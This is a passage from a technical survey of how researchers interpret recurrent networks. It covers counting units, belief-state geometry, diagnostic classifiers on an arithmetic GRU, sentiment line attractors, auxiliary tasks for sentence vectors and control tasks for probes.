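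The network whose plot looked more like counting generalised less well. In the n = 8 network, a's moved the state steadily along one unit and b's moved it along the other, which looks like counting the a's and then the b's. But given nine a's, the network predicted the end of the string after eight b's. The n = 16 network had a less intuitive oscillation, yet it generalised well beyond its training strings. It also predicted the end of strings such as aabaabbb, a pattern absent from its training.

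Everything Wiles and Elman's network does after the last a depends on its state at that point and the letters to come. If it stops at the right time for each n, that state must therefore differ for each n. So Wiles and Elman's view that nobody could read the exact count from the state while the a's were arriving cannot be quite right. The state encodes the count as its distance from a fixed point, which is easy to miss when looking for a unit whose value rises.

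Rodriguez and Wiles studied a task closer to real nesting, where each verb has to go with its own noun. They trained networks with five hidden units on strings of the form a^n b^m B^m A^n, so that a network had to keep the number of a's while it counted b's and B's. No network learned the whole training set, and the best one made errors on 28 of 68 strings, but it also handled some strings much longer than any in training, with up to nine of each letter. Its state after the last B was in a slightly different place for each n, though no single unit held the number of a's through the middle section. The analysis traced some of the errors to the oscillation, which after two or four a's left the state on the wrong side of the line where the network should have switched from predicting B to predicting A.

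### Adding instead of multiplying

An LSTM can count by adding to and subtracting from a cell value, instead of storing the count as a shrinking distance. With the forget and input gates both at 1, a candidate value of +1 adds one to the cell value and a candidate of −1 subtracts one. Errors in this counter add up but are not multiplied. Noise of 0.001 at every step, always in the same direction, would take 500 steps to reach half a count, so the counter would work up to about n = 250.

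*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) points out that this solution is also easy to learn and maintain, because it only requires gates and candidates to go to the ends of their ranges. A GRU cannot count this way because its new value is a weighted average of its old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it never leaves that range. To count, it has to set its gates to precise intermediate values and fit all the counts into a fixed interval. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision can recognise exactly the languages that finite-state machines can.

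To find out whether training leads to these solutions, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept strings of a^n b^n and reject others, with n up to 100. They did the same for a^n b^n c^n, which needs two counters, with n up to 50. They plotted the LSTM's cell state. A plot of the hidden state would not have shown the count, because the hidden value depends on tanh of the cell value, and tanh is almost the same for 20 and 30. The network only needs to distinguish zero from other values, and tanh preserves that distinction.

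In the LSTM trained on a^n b^n, the plot for a thousand a's followed by a thousand b's showed a clear counting unit. For a^n b^n c^n, two units counted. The GRU plots were much harder to interpret. Some units might have been counting within a limited range on a^n b^n, but they became erratic after about 1,750 letters, and the network began making mistakes on far shorter strings.

| | LSTM | GRU |
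|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n: first errors | after n = 256 | after n = 38 |
| a^n b^n c^n: first errors | after n = 100 | by n = 9 |
| Accuracy on random a^n b^n test strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy on random a^n b^n c^n test strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The test strings had n up to 200 in the second-to-last row and up to 150 in the last, with each letter's count shifted by at most two. The GRU's first error on a^n b^n was to accept strings with one extra b, at lengths well within its training range.

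The LSTM's errors are those a slightly inaccurate counter would make. Beyond n = 256, it rejected a^n b^n and accepted a^n b^(n+1). Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that do not quite reach the ends of their range, so that each a might add 0.99 while each b subtracts 0.98. A mismatch of 0.4% adds up to a whole b after 250 letters. The plot and the errors support the same explanation, although Weiss and colleagues did not change a counting unit's value to see whether the network's decision changed.

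The advantage over the GRU may matter less for ordinary language. People rarely nest clauses more than two or three deep, and a counter with a small range is enough for that.

### Swapping one count for another

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) added the missing intervention. They trained GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers on sequences of 1 to 20 demonstration symbols, then a trigger symbol, then the same number of response symbols. They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test generalisation, and analysed only networks with accuracy above 99%.

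The researchers used principal component analysis and other tools to examine the networks' states, but their main test began with a hypothesis written as a short program. The "Up-Down" program has one variable for the count, which goes up with each demonstration symbol and down with each response symbol, and another for the phase. The "Up-Up" program keeps separate counts of the two kinds of symbol and stops when they are equal. If a network works like the Up-Down program, some set of directions in its state space should hold the count and nothing else.

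To find those directions, distributed alignment search rotates the hidden state h into new coordinates z = Qh and assigns some to the count, some to the phase and the rest to everything else. Suppose one sequence has had three demonstration symbols and another eight. The researchers rotate both states, overwrite the count coordinates of the first with those of the second, rotate the result back, and let the network continue. After the trigger, it should produce eight response symbols instead of three. Training adjusts Q so that the effects of such swaps match the program's predictions as closely as possible.

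In the recurrent networks, Grant and colleagues found a single count that rose before the trigger and fell after it. The count was graded, with signs of a continuum rather than separate symbols. The transformers reached the same accuracy, but generally by recomputing the count from the earlier input symbols at each step. A recurrent network can't do this because it can access those symbols only through its state.

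Elman's plots of grammatical number lacked this kind of test. The test also does not require the count to have a large variance, since the search selects directions by their effect on behaviour. But the match between network and program ranged from very close to none at all, depending on the type and size of network and on small changes to the task. Grant and colleagues dealt with the failures by allowing linear transformations that are more flexible than rotations. A more flexible search is more likely to find some transformation that makes the swaps work, so success with a rotation is stronger evidence that the network itself keeps the count separate.

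### Deriving the shape beforehand

In all these studies, researchers trained a network and then tried to understand its states. In another line of work, researchers first calculate what an ideal predictor's state space should look like, then check whether trained networks match it.

The calculation requires a known source of data, usually a hidden Markov model. This is a generator that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. For each symbol x there is a matrix T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the generator, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. An observer who knows these matrices but cannot see the current state can only assign a probability to each state. These probabilities form a row vector η, the belief state. After symbol x, the new belief state is

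η' = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

where the bold-free 1 at the end stands for a column of ones, so that the denominator adds up the entries of η T(x). That sum is the probability of the symbol x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Take a made-up generator with two hidden states and two symbols, a and b, where

T(a) = [0.6 0.1; 0.1 0.2]

T(b) = [0.1 0.2; 0.3 0.4]

and the semicolon separates the rows. If the observer starts with η = (0.5, 0.5) and receives an a, then

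η T(a) = (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = (0.35, 0.15)

The entries add up to 0.5, so the new belief state is (0.7, 0.3). The a has made the first hidden state more likely. If a b comes next, the belief state becomes about (0.38, 0.62).

If the generator has two hidden states, every belief state lies on a line between certainty about the first and certainty about the second, and if it has three, every belief state lies in a triangle. Plotting the belief state after every possible sequence produces a pattern, which is a fractal for some generators. A network trained to predict the generator's output should arrange its internal states in this pattern, up to a linear transformation.

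Recurrent networks are natural candidates because their update, like the belief update, needs only the previous state and the new symbol. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, cite earlier work that found the geometry in recurrent networks, but their own experiments used transformers trained on Mess3, a family of generators with three hidden states and three symbols. The principal components of the final layer's activations showed a fractal triangle that closely matched the calculated one. In some cases they rotated the components slightly to line them up with the theory, which doesn't change the shape because rotation preserves the distances between points.

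Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, located the pattern differently. They gave six existing language models, also transformers, long sequences from 40 generators. They then fitted a probe, a linear regression from a model's activations to the calculated belief states, and plotted its output. The probe can magnify directions along which the activations hardly vary and discard everything else, so it can find a pattern that the leading principal components would miss. But the plot shows the activations only after the probe has fitted them to the expected shape, so it is another way of displaying the probe's accuracy and provides no independent evidence.

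The accuracy therefore needs the same checks as for any other probe. One of the models has 4,096 activation values per position, but each regression was fitted to only 1,000 positions. With more values than examples, a regression can usually fit its training data perfectly, whatever the target. Balcells and colleagues tested each regression on 4,000 other positions, where regressions on the best layer explained between 83 and 99% of the variance in the belief states. When they shuffled the belief states among positions or replaced them with random ones, the regressions explained very little.

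For Mess3 generators, a linear transformation converts belief states into next-symbol probabilities and back. A network that represented only those probabilities could therefore produce the same triangle, and no linear probe could distinguish the two cases. The other three families of generators that Balcells and colleagues used do not have this property, and for them the regressions recovered more about the belief states than next-symbol probabilities could account for, broadly in line with the theory.

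Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the directions that the regression had found. Setting the activations along these directions to match the correct belief state left the models' predictions about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief state made them much worse. This is better evidence that the models used this information than the picture is.

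## An arithmetic network: where inspection by eye falls short

The smallest counting networks had two hidden units, so a single two-dimensional plot could show their whole state. Hupkes and colleagues studied a network with 15 units and the task of working out the value of bracketed sums, which involves real nesting. Plots of its units gave them hints but no answer, so they turned to diagnostic classifiers.

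### Two ways to work out a sum

The language has words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, for "plus" and "minus", and for the two brackets. An expression is either a single number or two expressions joined by an operator inside a pair of brackets, and its meaning is its value. An expression with nine numbers also has eight operators and 16 brackets, for a total of 33 symbols.

A recurrent network receives these symbols one at a time, from left to right. Hupkes and colleagues describe two strategies for doing sums under this restriction. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the result so far and the operator on a stack, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it uses the stored operator to combine the stored result with the new one.

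The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. A minus sign before a bracket reverses the operators inside, so the strategy also needs a mode, plus or minus, that determines whether to add or subtract the next number. A minus sign flips the mode, and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket stores the current mode on a stack, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

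The table follows both strategies through ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), which equals −1. Each row gives the values after the symbol on the left.

| Symbol | Recursive: current result | Recursive: stored results | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | plus |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | plus |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | minus |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | minus |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | minus |
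| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | minus |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | plus |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | plus |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | minus |
| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | minus |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | minus |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | minus |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | plus |

Both strategies give the right answer, so a correct output does not show which one a network uses. Their intermediate results differ, though. After the 3, the recursive result is −1, the value of the innermost bracket, while the running total is 6, because 5 − (2 − 3) = 6.

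Some expressions cannot be used to tell the strategies apart. In a left-branching expression such as ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ), all the opening brackets come before the first number, and the recursive result equals the running total at every step. In a right-branching expression such as ( 2 − ( 3 + 7 ) ), the two values first differ at the second opening bracket.

### A network that plots could explain

Hupkes and colleagues first analysed a tree-structured network, which receives the bracketing as part of its input and works from the innermost brackets outwards. At each bracket, it combines a vector for the left expression, one for the operator and one for the right expression:

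p = tanh(W_L x_L + W_M x_M + W_R x_R + b)

Every vector has two coordinates, so each stage of this calculation can be plotted in two dimensions. In training, each network had to judge whether the first of two expressions was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. Six of the eight trained networks were right 98 to 99% of the time, and the other two did no better than chance.

The researchers split the formula into three steps, which they call project, sum and squash. Projecting means multiplying each vector by its own matrix. Before this step, the vectors for the numbers lie along a diagonal line in no obvious order. The matrices for the left and right positions move the number vectors into two orderly arrangements, nearly at right angles to each other. The projections of "plus" and "minus" are roughly opposite.

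Adding the three projections and the constant b gives a point near the horizontal axis if the operator is "plus", and near the vertical axis if it is "minus". Its coordinate along that axis is well above 1, and tanh squashes it to about 1. Additions therefore end up on a vertical line and subtractions on a horizontal one, and the position along the line encodes the value.

The vectors for single numbers do not lie on these lines, but the left and right matrices send them to the same places as the vectors for bracket results. The network can therefore use the result of one bracket as input to the next, and repeat the step at any depth. The pattern still held in a plot of 2,000 expressions with nine numbers.

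This network is recursive by design, so Hupkes and colleagues already knew what it was computing and only had to find out how. Plots explained less about the recurrent network partly because it has more units, but also because the researchers had to find out both what it was computing and how.

### Looking at single units and gates

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs with 15 units each to output the value of an arithmetic expression after reading its last symbol. The training set had 3,000 expressions for each of five lengths, between one and seven numbers. Most of the GRUs also generalised to lengths missing from the training set, and their error grew only slowly as expressions grew to nine numbers. Right-branching expressions were much harder than left-branching ones.

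To examine the best GRU, the researchers borrowed two techniques from *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015), which trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. The first technique colours each character of a text according to the value of one LSTM cell. Some cells had an obvious role. One tracked the length of the line, starting high and falling with every character until the next line began. Another was active inside quotation marks, even over a stretch of about 230 characters, which is surprising because the training signal went back only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised.

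Quotation marks and line breaks are visible in the text, so a reader can easily recognise a unit that tracks them. The mode of a calculation depends on all the earlier minus signs and brackets, so Hupkes and colleagues printed it next to the input in their plots of the GRU. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode changed from plus to minus. Unit 15 seemed to respond to minus signs but also to other things, and unit 10 might have marked the scope of a minus sign (the part of the expression it applies to). The published plots cover three expressions.

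The researchers also checked how strongly the output layer weights these units. Unit 1 has a negative weight, and unit 12 has hardly any influence on the output. But these weights are weak evidence about whether the GRU uses either unit to represent the mode. The mode determines what happens to the next number, so a mode unit has to influence other units rather than the output. The mode is also always plus at the end of an expression, so a unit that encoded only the mode would add the same constant to every answer, whatever its weight. A better test would be to change a unit's value halfway through an expression and see whether the GRU adds the next number instead of subtracting it.

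The second technique measures how often gates are saturated. Karpathy and colleagues call a gate left-saturated when its value is below 0.1 and right-saturated when it is above 0.9, and they plot the fraction of time each gate spends in each state. Several forget gates in their LSTMs were right-saturated almost all the time, so their cells kept their values for very long periods. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, which means every cell used its past to some degree. Gates in the first layer were saturated much less often in either direction, which the researchers struggled to explain.

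In the arithmetic GRU, where an update gate of 1 means "keep", some units preserved their values much of the time, and a few did so more often in longer expressions. Several reset gates were often left-saturated, which prevents the previous state from affecting the candidate value. These statistics show how a unit handles information but not what information it holds. For example, a gate could be saturated half of the time whether it saturates inside brackets or at random.

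*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) is an interactive tool that can make the search more systematic. It draws each unit as a line across the words of a text. The researcher selects a stretch of words, such as a noun phrase, and sets a threshold. The tool picks out the units that stay above the threshold, then searches a large data set for other stretches where the same units are active and displays them with annotations such as parts of speech. If most of the matches are also noun phrases, the researcher has some evidence that these units mark noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues rejected the usual heatmaps, in which colour represents each unit's value, partly because they scale badly to large numbers of units.

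### Testing the strategies with classifiers

To decide between the two strategies, Hupkes and colleagues calculated the values each one requires after every symbol, as in the table above. They trained linear models to predict these values from the GRU's hidden state. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and required values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive result. A classifier for the mode was 98 to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% accurate on those with nine.

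This comparison is more informative than a single high accuracy. Both predictions came from linear models given the same states, so the difference can't be due to one model being more flexible. The recursive result may be a harder target, though, because it drops to zero at every opening bracket. The researchers also didn't alter the running total inside the GRU to see whether its answer changed.

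In the cumulative strategy, the running total changes only when a number arrives. Plotting the predictions showed that the total decoded from the GRU drifted at every symbol, which the correlations had not revealed. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network integrates information more gradually than their strategy does.

The classifiers for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching expressions and badly on right-branching ones, which is the opposite of what the strategy implies. The strategy needs its stored modes for left-branching expressions, where closing brackets come between the numbers, but not for right-branching ones, where all the closing brackets come after the last number and the mode no longer matters.

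The good fit on left-branching expressions also doesn't favour the cumulative strategy over the recursive one, since both require the same results there. Only other expressions can provide evidence that distinguishes the two strategies, and that evidence is weakest for expressions that branch entirely to the right.

Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, proposed that the networks start to store modes only when a minus sign comes before a bracket. In a left-branching expression, all the brackets open before any minus sign, so the stack stays almost empty. New classifiers supported this idea. They could use the hidden states of nearly all the networks to predict whether the current symbol was within the scope of a minus sign, and how many brackets had to close before that scope ended.

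This refinement explains why left-branching expressions are easy, but it explains the difficulty of right-branching ones only if storing modes burdens a network even when it never needs to retrieve them. If that is so, right-branching expressions with only plus signs should be as easy as left-branching ones.

The classifier for the scope of a minus sign gave large weights to several units, which suggested a distributed code. But when Hupkes set all but one of its weights to zero, a single unit was enough to predict the scope almost perfectly in both the best GRU and the best LSTM. A plot of that unit could have shown the scope clearly to someone who knew what to look for.

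### Do plots fail in larger networks?

Hupkes and colleagues argue that visual inspection produces qualitative impressions of small parts of a network, based on too few examples, and that these problems get worse as networks grow. LSTMVis partly addresses the shortage of examples by searching a whole data set, so a researcher can count the matches. More recently, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, plot how units change over both a sequence and the course of training, and compare the plots with numerical results from linear probes and ablations of individual time steps. Their main tests on trained networks use brain recordings and body movements, not language.

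LSTMVis does not resolve Hupkes and colleagues' other objection, that plots of single units miss distributed codes and are hard to interpret when one unit has several functions. If the information shifts every unit only slightly, it may not push any unit past the threshold.

*Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) questions whether raw activation values reveal much about how information flows through a network. The paper trains a linear classifier to predict the next word from each internal vector of an LSTM with two layers of 300 units, and displays the predictions. These make different vectors easy to compare, but they are the output of a probe rather than the vectors themselves. The classifier did almost as well as the LSTM when it used the top layer's hidden state, and far worse with that layer's cell state. The cell state may still contain useful information,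 since it can hold information for later words.

Principal components can show distributed codes, and are most useful when a few of them account for most of the variance in the state. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found that a few were enough in networks trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the individual units seemed impossible to interpret, but two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance. The states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more dimensions.

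The plots showed the state starting near the middle and moving one way with each positive word and the other way with each negative word. Neutral words hardly moved it. The explanation is a line of fixed points: without input, the state stays roughly where it is on the line, so its position stores a running score. How long a direction in state space preserves information depends on its rate λ:

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

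After τ words, about 37% of a displacement in that direction remains. The slowest direction had a τ of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end the slowest direction retains about 84% (e^(−0.175)) of the first word's effect, and the next two retain about 17%. Every other direction loses it faster. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in four types of recurrent network and three sets of reviews, except for a simple recurrent network that had a different solution.

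This result shows that a plot can reveal simple structure in a network whose individual units look very complicated. However, the task requires little more than a single score. A model that ignored word order classified 93.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and it did slightly better than the LSTM on IMDB film reviews (88.5% against 86.9%). Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism is consistent with ignoring word order, and they suspect that another mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad". Their account is also approximate. When they replaced the LSTM with linear approximations around its fixed points, small errors built up over each review and classification became much worse.

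*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a GRU trained on a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network still had a line of fixed points, with additional directions along which the effects of these two words faded. But "not" always affects a fixed number of words in this task, whereas a minus sign in the arithmetic language applies until a bracket ends its scope, however far away that is.

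A study of requests to a voice assistant gives weaker support for low-dimensional plots. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained networks to recognise seven types of request, such as playing music or asking about the weather. In a GRU with 16 units, five components accounted for 95% of the variance. The states after the last word formed seven clear clusters, each aligned with the output weights for one type. But this GRU has only one more unit than the arithmetic GRU, and five dimensions out of 16 is not a large reduction. The sentiment study does not give the size of its hidden layers, so neither study shows how well such plots work as networks grow.

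The number of dimensions also varied more than earlier results had suggested. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) found that networks sorting texts into N separate classes accumulate evidence in N − 1 dimensions, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) still describes this as the general pattern. For seven types of request, that would mean six dimensions. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found that the number depended on the sizes of the hidden layer and the word vectors. The networks whose fixed points they list had three to five attracting points.

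Neither sentiment nor request type is a syntactic property. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* acknowledges that accumulating evidence cannot by itself solve language modelling or translation, though it may be part of the solution. To choose the right verb forms in a nested sentence, a network has to store the grammatical number of each subject until its verb is due, and match each verb to the right subject. It also has to store whatever else it needs to predict the other words. The directions that matter for agreement could therefore account for very little of the variance. Elman, for example, had to go as far as the eleventh component to see embedding.

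## Sentence vectors tested with auxiliary tasks

A classifier can find a direction that accounts for very little of the variance, because it is trained to predict specific labels. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to apply classifiers to sentence vectors, each of which represents a whole sentence. Engineers compared such vectors by how well they worked as input for other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, but the results revealed little about what the vectors contained. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from its vector.

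### Length, words and order

Adi and colleagues took their main sentence vectors from LSTM auto-encoders. One LSTM, the encoder, reads a sentence, and a second, the decoder, is trained to reproduce the sentence from the encoder's final vector. The researchers trained auto-encoders with vectors of 100 to 1,000 units on a million Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words, then discarded the decoders and froze the encoders.

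The auxiliary tasks used 200,000 of the sentences the encoders had been trained on, so the results show the encoders' best-case performance. Of these sentences, 150,000 were used to train the classifiers, 25,000 to tune them and 25,000 to test them. Each classifier was a small network with one hidden layer.

In the length task, the classifier receives the sentence vector and chooses between eight ranges, such as 5 to 8 words. Always choosing the most common range is right 20.1% of the time. In the word-content task, the classifier also receives the vector of one word and decides whether that word is in the sentence. When the researchers drew the absent words from the whole vocabulary, classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually present, so the researchers instead drew the absent words from those that were correct answers for other sentences. In the word-order task, the classifier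 receives the sentence vector and two words from the sentence, and decides which comes first. Chance is 50% in the word-content and word-order tasks.

With enough units, classifiers recovered sentence length from the LSTM vectors with 82 to 87% accuracy. Accuracy on word order reached 91% with 1,000 units. Accuracy on word content rose up to 750 units and then fell, although the decoder kept getting better at reproducing sentences. Adi and colleagues suggest that the largest decoder predicted words from context so well that the vector needed to contain less information.

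### What an average gives away

The researchers ran the same tasks on a much cruder sentence vector, the average of its word vectors. Classifiers using this average were right about word order 70% of the time, even though "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have exactly the same average. They were also right about sentence length 45 to 65% of the time, although dividing by the number of words would seem to remove that information.

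The clue to length is the norm of the vector, its distance from the origin. Suppose that each coordinate of the word vectors varies independently around zero with variance σ². Averaging n words reduces that variance to σ²/n. With d coordinates, the norm of the average s is therefore about

|s| ≈ σ √(d/n)

The vector for a 20-word sentence then has half the norm of the vector for a 5-word sentence. Between 30 and 40 words, the norm falls by only 13%. Adi and colleagues measured the norms and found this pattern, with most of the decrease among the shorter sentences. Particular words could also have indicated the length, for instance if "which" is more common in long sentences. To check this, the researchers replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy fell only slightly.

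A classifier can often guess the order of two words without the sentence vector, because some words usually come before others in English. Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector from the classifier's input and trained it again on the two word vectors alone. Accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points for sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors, but much further for those from the LSTM. An average does show which other words are present, and they can make one order more likely.

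In another control, the words of every sentence were shuffled before encoding. The average of the word vectors is the same in any order, so its accuracy on word order fell to chance. The LSTM vectors did almost as well as before on all three tasks, so they record word order even in sequences that no English speaker would produce.

That ability is closer to memory than to syntax. The decoder, by contrast, depended heavily on normal word order. When the words were shuffled, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original sentence from 0 to 100, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. Another encoder, trained to predict neighbouring sentences, also depended more on normal order, and shuffling reduced its accuracy on the length task from 82.1% to 68.2%. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks do not measure syntactic abilities.

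### Tasks about syntax

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues designed ten auxiliary tasks, three of which they class as syntactic. The classifier receives only the sentence vector, not a pair of words from which it could guess the answer. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all from books. An automatic parser supplied the grammatical labels.

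In the tree-depth task, a classifier predicts how many levels the sentence's parse tree has, from 5 to 12. Long sentences usually have deeper trees, so the researchers selected sentences to remove this correlation. A classifier given only the sentence length scored 18.1%, compared with 17.9% for always choosing the most common depth.

In the top-constituents task, a classifier predicts which phrases make up a sentence at its highest level. "Yesterday the old dog slept", for example, consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The classifier chooses from the 19 most common phrase sequences and "other". In the word-order task, half of the sentences have two adjacent words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?", and the classifier has to identify those sentences.

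Conneau and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which has no recurrent state, with two kinds of bidirectional LSTM, which combine one network reading forwards with another reading backwards. They trained each on seven tasks and also tested untrained versions with random weights. All of them started from the same pretrained word vectors. The table gives percentage accuracy for the better kind of LSTM, whose sentence vector consists of each unit's highest value across the sentence.

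| Sentence vector | Tree depth | Top constituents | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 17.9 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of word vectors | 37.1 | 68.1 | 50.8 |
| LSTM, untrained | 46.2 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 41.6 | 70.5 | 65.1 |
| LSTM trained as an auto-encoder | 45.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| LSTM trained to translate into French | 51.7 | 81.9 | 73.7 |
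| LSTM trained to write out parse trees | 63.8 | 89.6 | 82.1 |
| Estimated ceiling | 84.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 |

On each task, the untrained LSTM achieves about 85% of the translation LSTM's large improvement over always giving the most common answer. Learning to translate adds between 3 and 10 points. As in Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the classifier can learn much of the task itself, here from the pretrained word vectors and the information about word position that random recurrent weights mix in.

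The LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did worse than the untrained LSTM on all three tasks. Yet this kind of training produced the best vectors for practical tasks such as classifying reviews. Identifying which words a sentence contains was the only auxiliary task whose scores rose with the scores on every practical task. How well a classifier can recover syntax from a vector is therefore a poor guide to how useful the vector is.

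The parse-tree LSTM scored above the ceiling on the top-constituents task, which Conneau and colleagues had set by checking 200 of the parser's labels by hand. The LSTM had trained on output from the same parser, so it had probably learned to reproduce the parser's mistakes.

Another of the ten tasks is to predict whether the main subject is singular or plural. The average of the word vectors scored 82.1% and the translation LSTM 90.3%. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's number is also the most common number in the sentence, so a classifier can usually succeed without identifying the subject. As with Linzen and colleagues' nouns-only model, only the results for sentences with attractors would reveal much about syntax.

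### The same method with a different target

Belinkov places all these experiments in the same framework as the arithmetic study by Hupkes and colleagues, because auxiliary and diagnostic classifiers are trained in the same way.

Hupkes and colleagues had a state for every symbol, so they could look for evidence of how the network reached its answer, whereas a sentence vector shows only what information remains at the end.

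In Elman's network, the paths for singular and plural subjects converged at the main verb. A classifier for subject number could therefore do badly on the final state of such a network, even though the network needed that number earlier to predict a verb that agreed with the subject.

Using a single vector makes encoders easier to compare, however. Conneau and colleagues note that their method works with any encoder that produces a sentence vector. A word average has no sequence of states to examine, but it can still serve as a baseline. Auxiliary tasks are useful for comparing representations, but they are not an independent check on the results of diagnostic classification.

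### When a classifier fails

Adi and colleagues assume that if they cannot train a classifier to predict a property from a vector, the vector either does not encode that property or does not encode it in a useful form. Hupkes and colleagues also treat low accuracy as a sign that the information is absent.

For example, suppose a unit's value is 0 for every singular subject, −1 for half of the plural subjects and +1 for the other half. A linear classifier can only split these values at one point, so it will put half of the plurals on the same side as the singulars. With equal numbers of singulars and plurals, its best possible accuracy is 75%. A classifier with a hidden layer can compute the distance from zero and reach 100%.

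A linear classifier can miss some of the information about sentence length in averaged word vectors, because that information is partly in the vector's norm, and vectors with the same norm can point in any direction. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier predicted length from the averages with 54.8% accuracy, and a classifier with a hidden layer reached 66.6%.

Their auto-encoder's result is more puzzling. In the word-content task, a classifier must identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. It found the right word from the auto-encoder's vector only 17.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the untrained LSTM, even though an auto-encoder is trained to reproduce the words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector stores them in a form that their classifier could not easily read. That is plausible, especially because the classifier for this task was linear.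 But the auto-encoder was trained on parliamentary proceedings and tested on sentences from books, so its vector may be missing some of the words.

Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, provide clearer evidence from BERT, a transformer. They used an existing method to remove gender bias from its word vectors. A linear classifier distinguished masculine-biased from feminine-biased words with 99.95% accuracy before the removal and 48.7% afterwards, slightly worse than guessing.

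They also measured the bias without training a classifier, using each word's 100 nearest neighbours. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words around it fell only slightly, from 0.638 to 0.601, so the bias was still present in how the vectors grouped together. The removal method specifically targets what a linear classifier can find, so this result shows that a classifier can miss information that is present, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks.

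A failed classifier shows that this type of classifier, with this amount of training data, could not extract the property from the vector. A more flexible classifier is less likely to miss the property, but its success is harder to interpret because it may have learned the task itself.

### Measuring what the classifier learned

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much the classifier contributes. Suppose the real task is to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "runs" always a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the classifier can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its label. The measure is

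selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a set of word representations from a two-layer bidirectional LSTM trained as a language model. The table gives the results for its first layer.

| Classifier | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
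| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three classifiers are almost equally accurate. But the large classifier could learn meaningless labels nearly as well as real part-of-speech labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech. Dropout, a common way to restrain a classifier by randomly switching off units during training, did not help.

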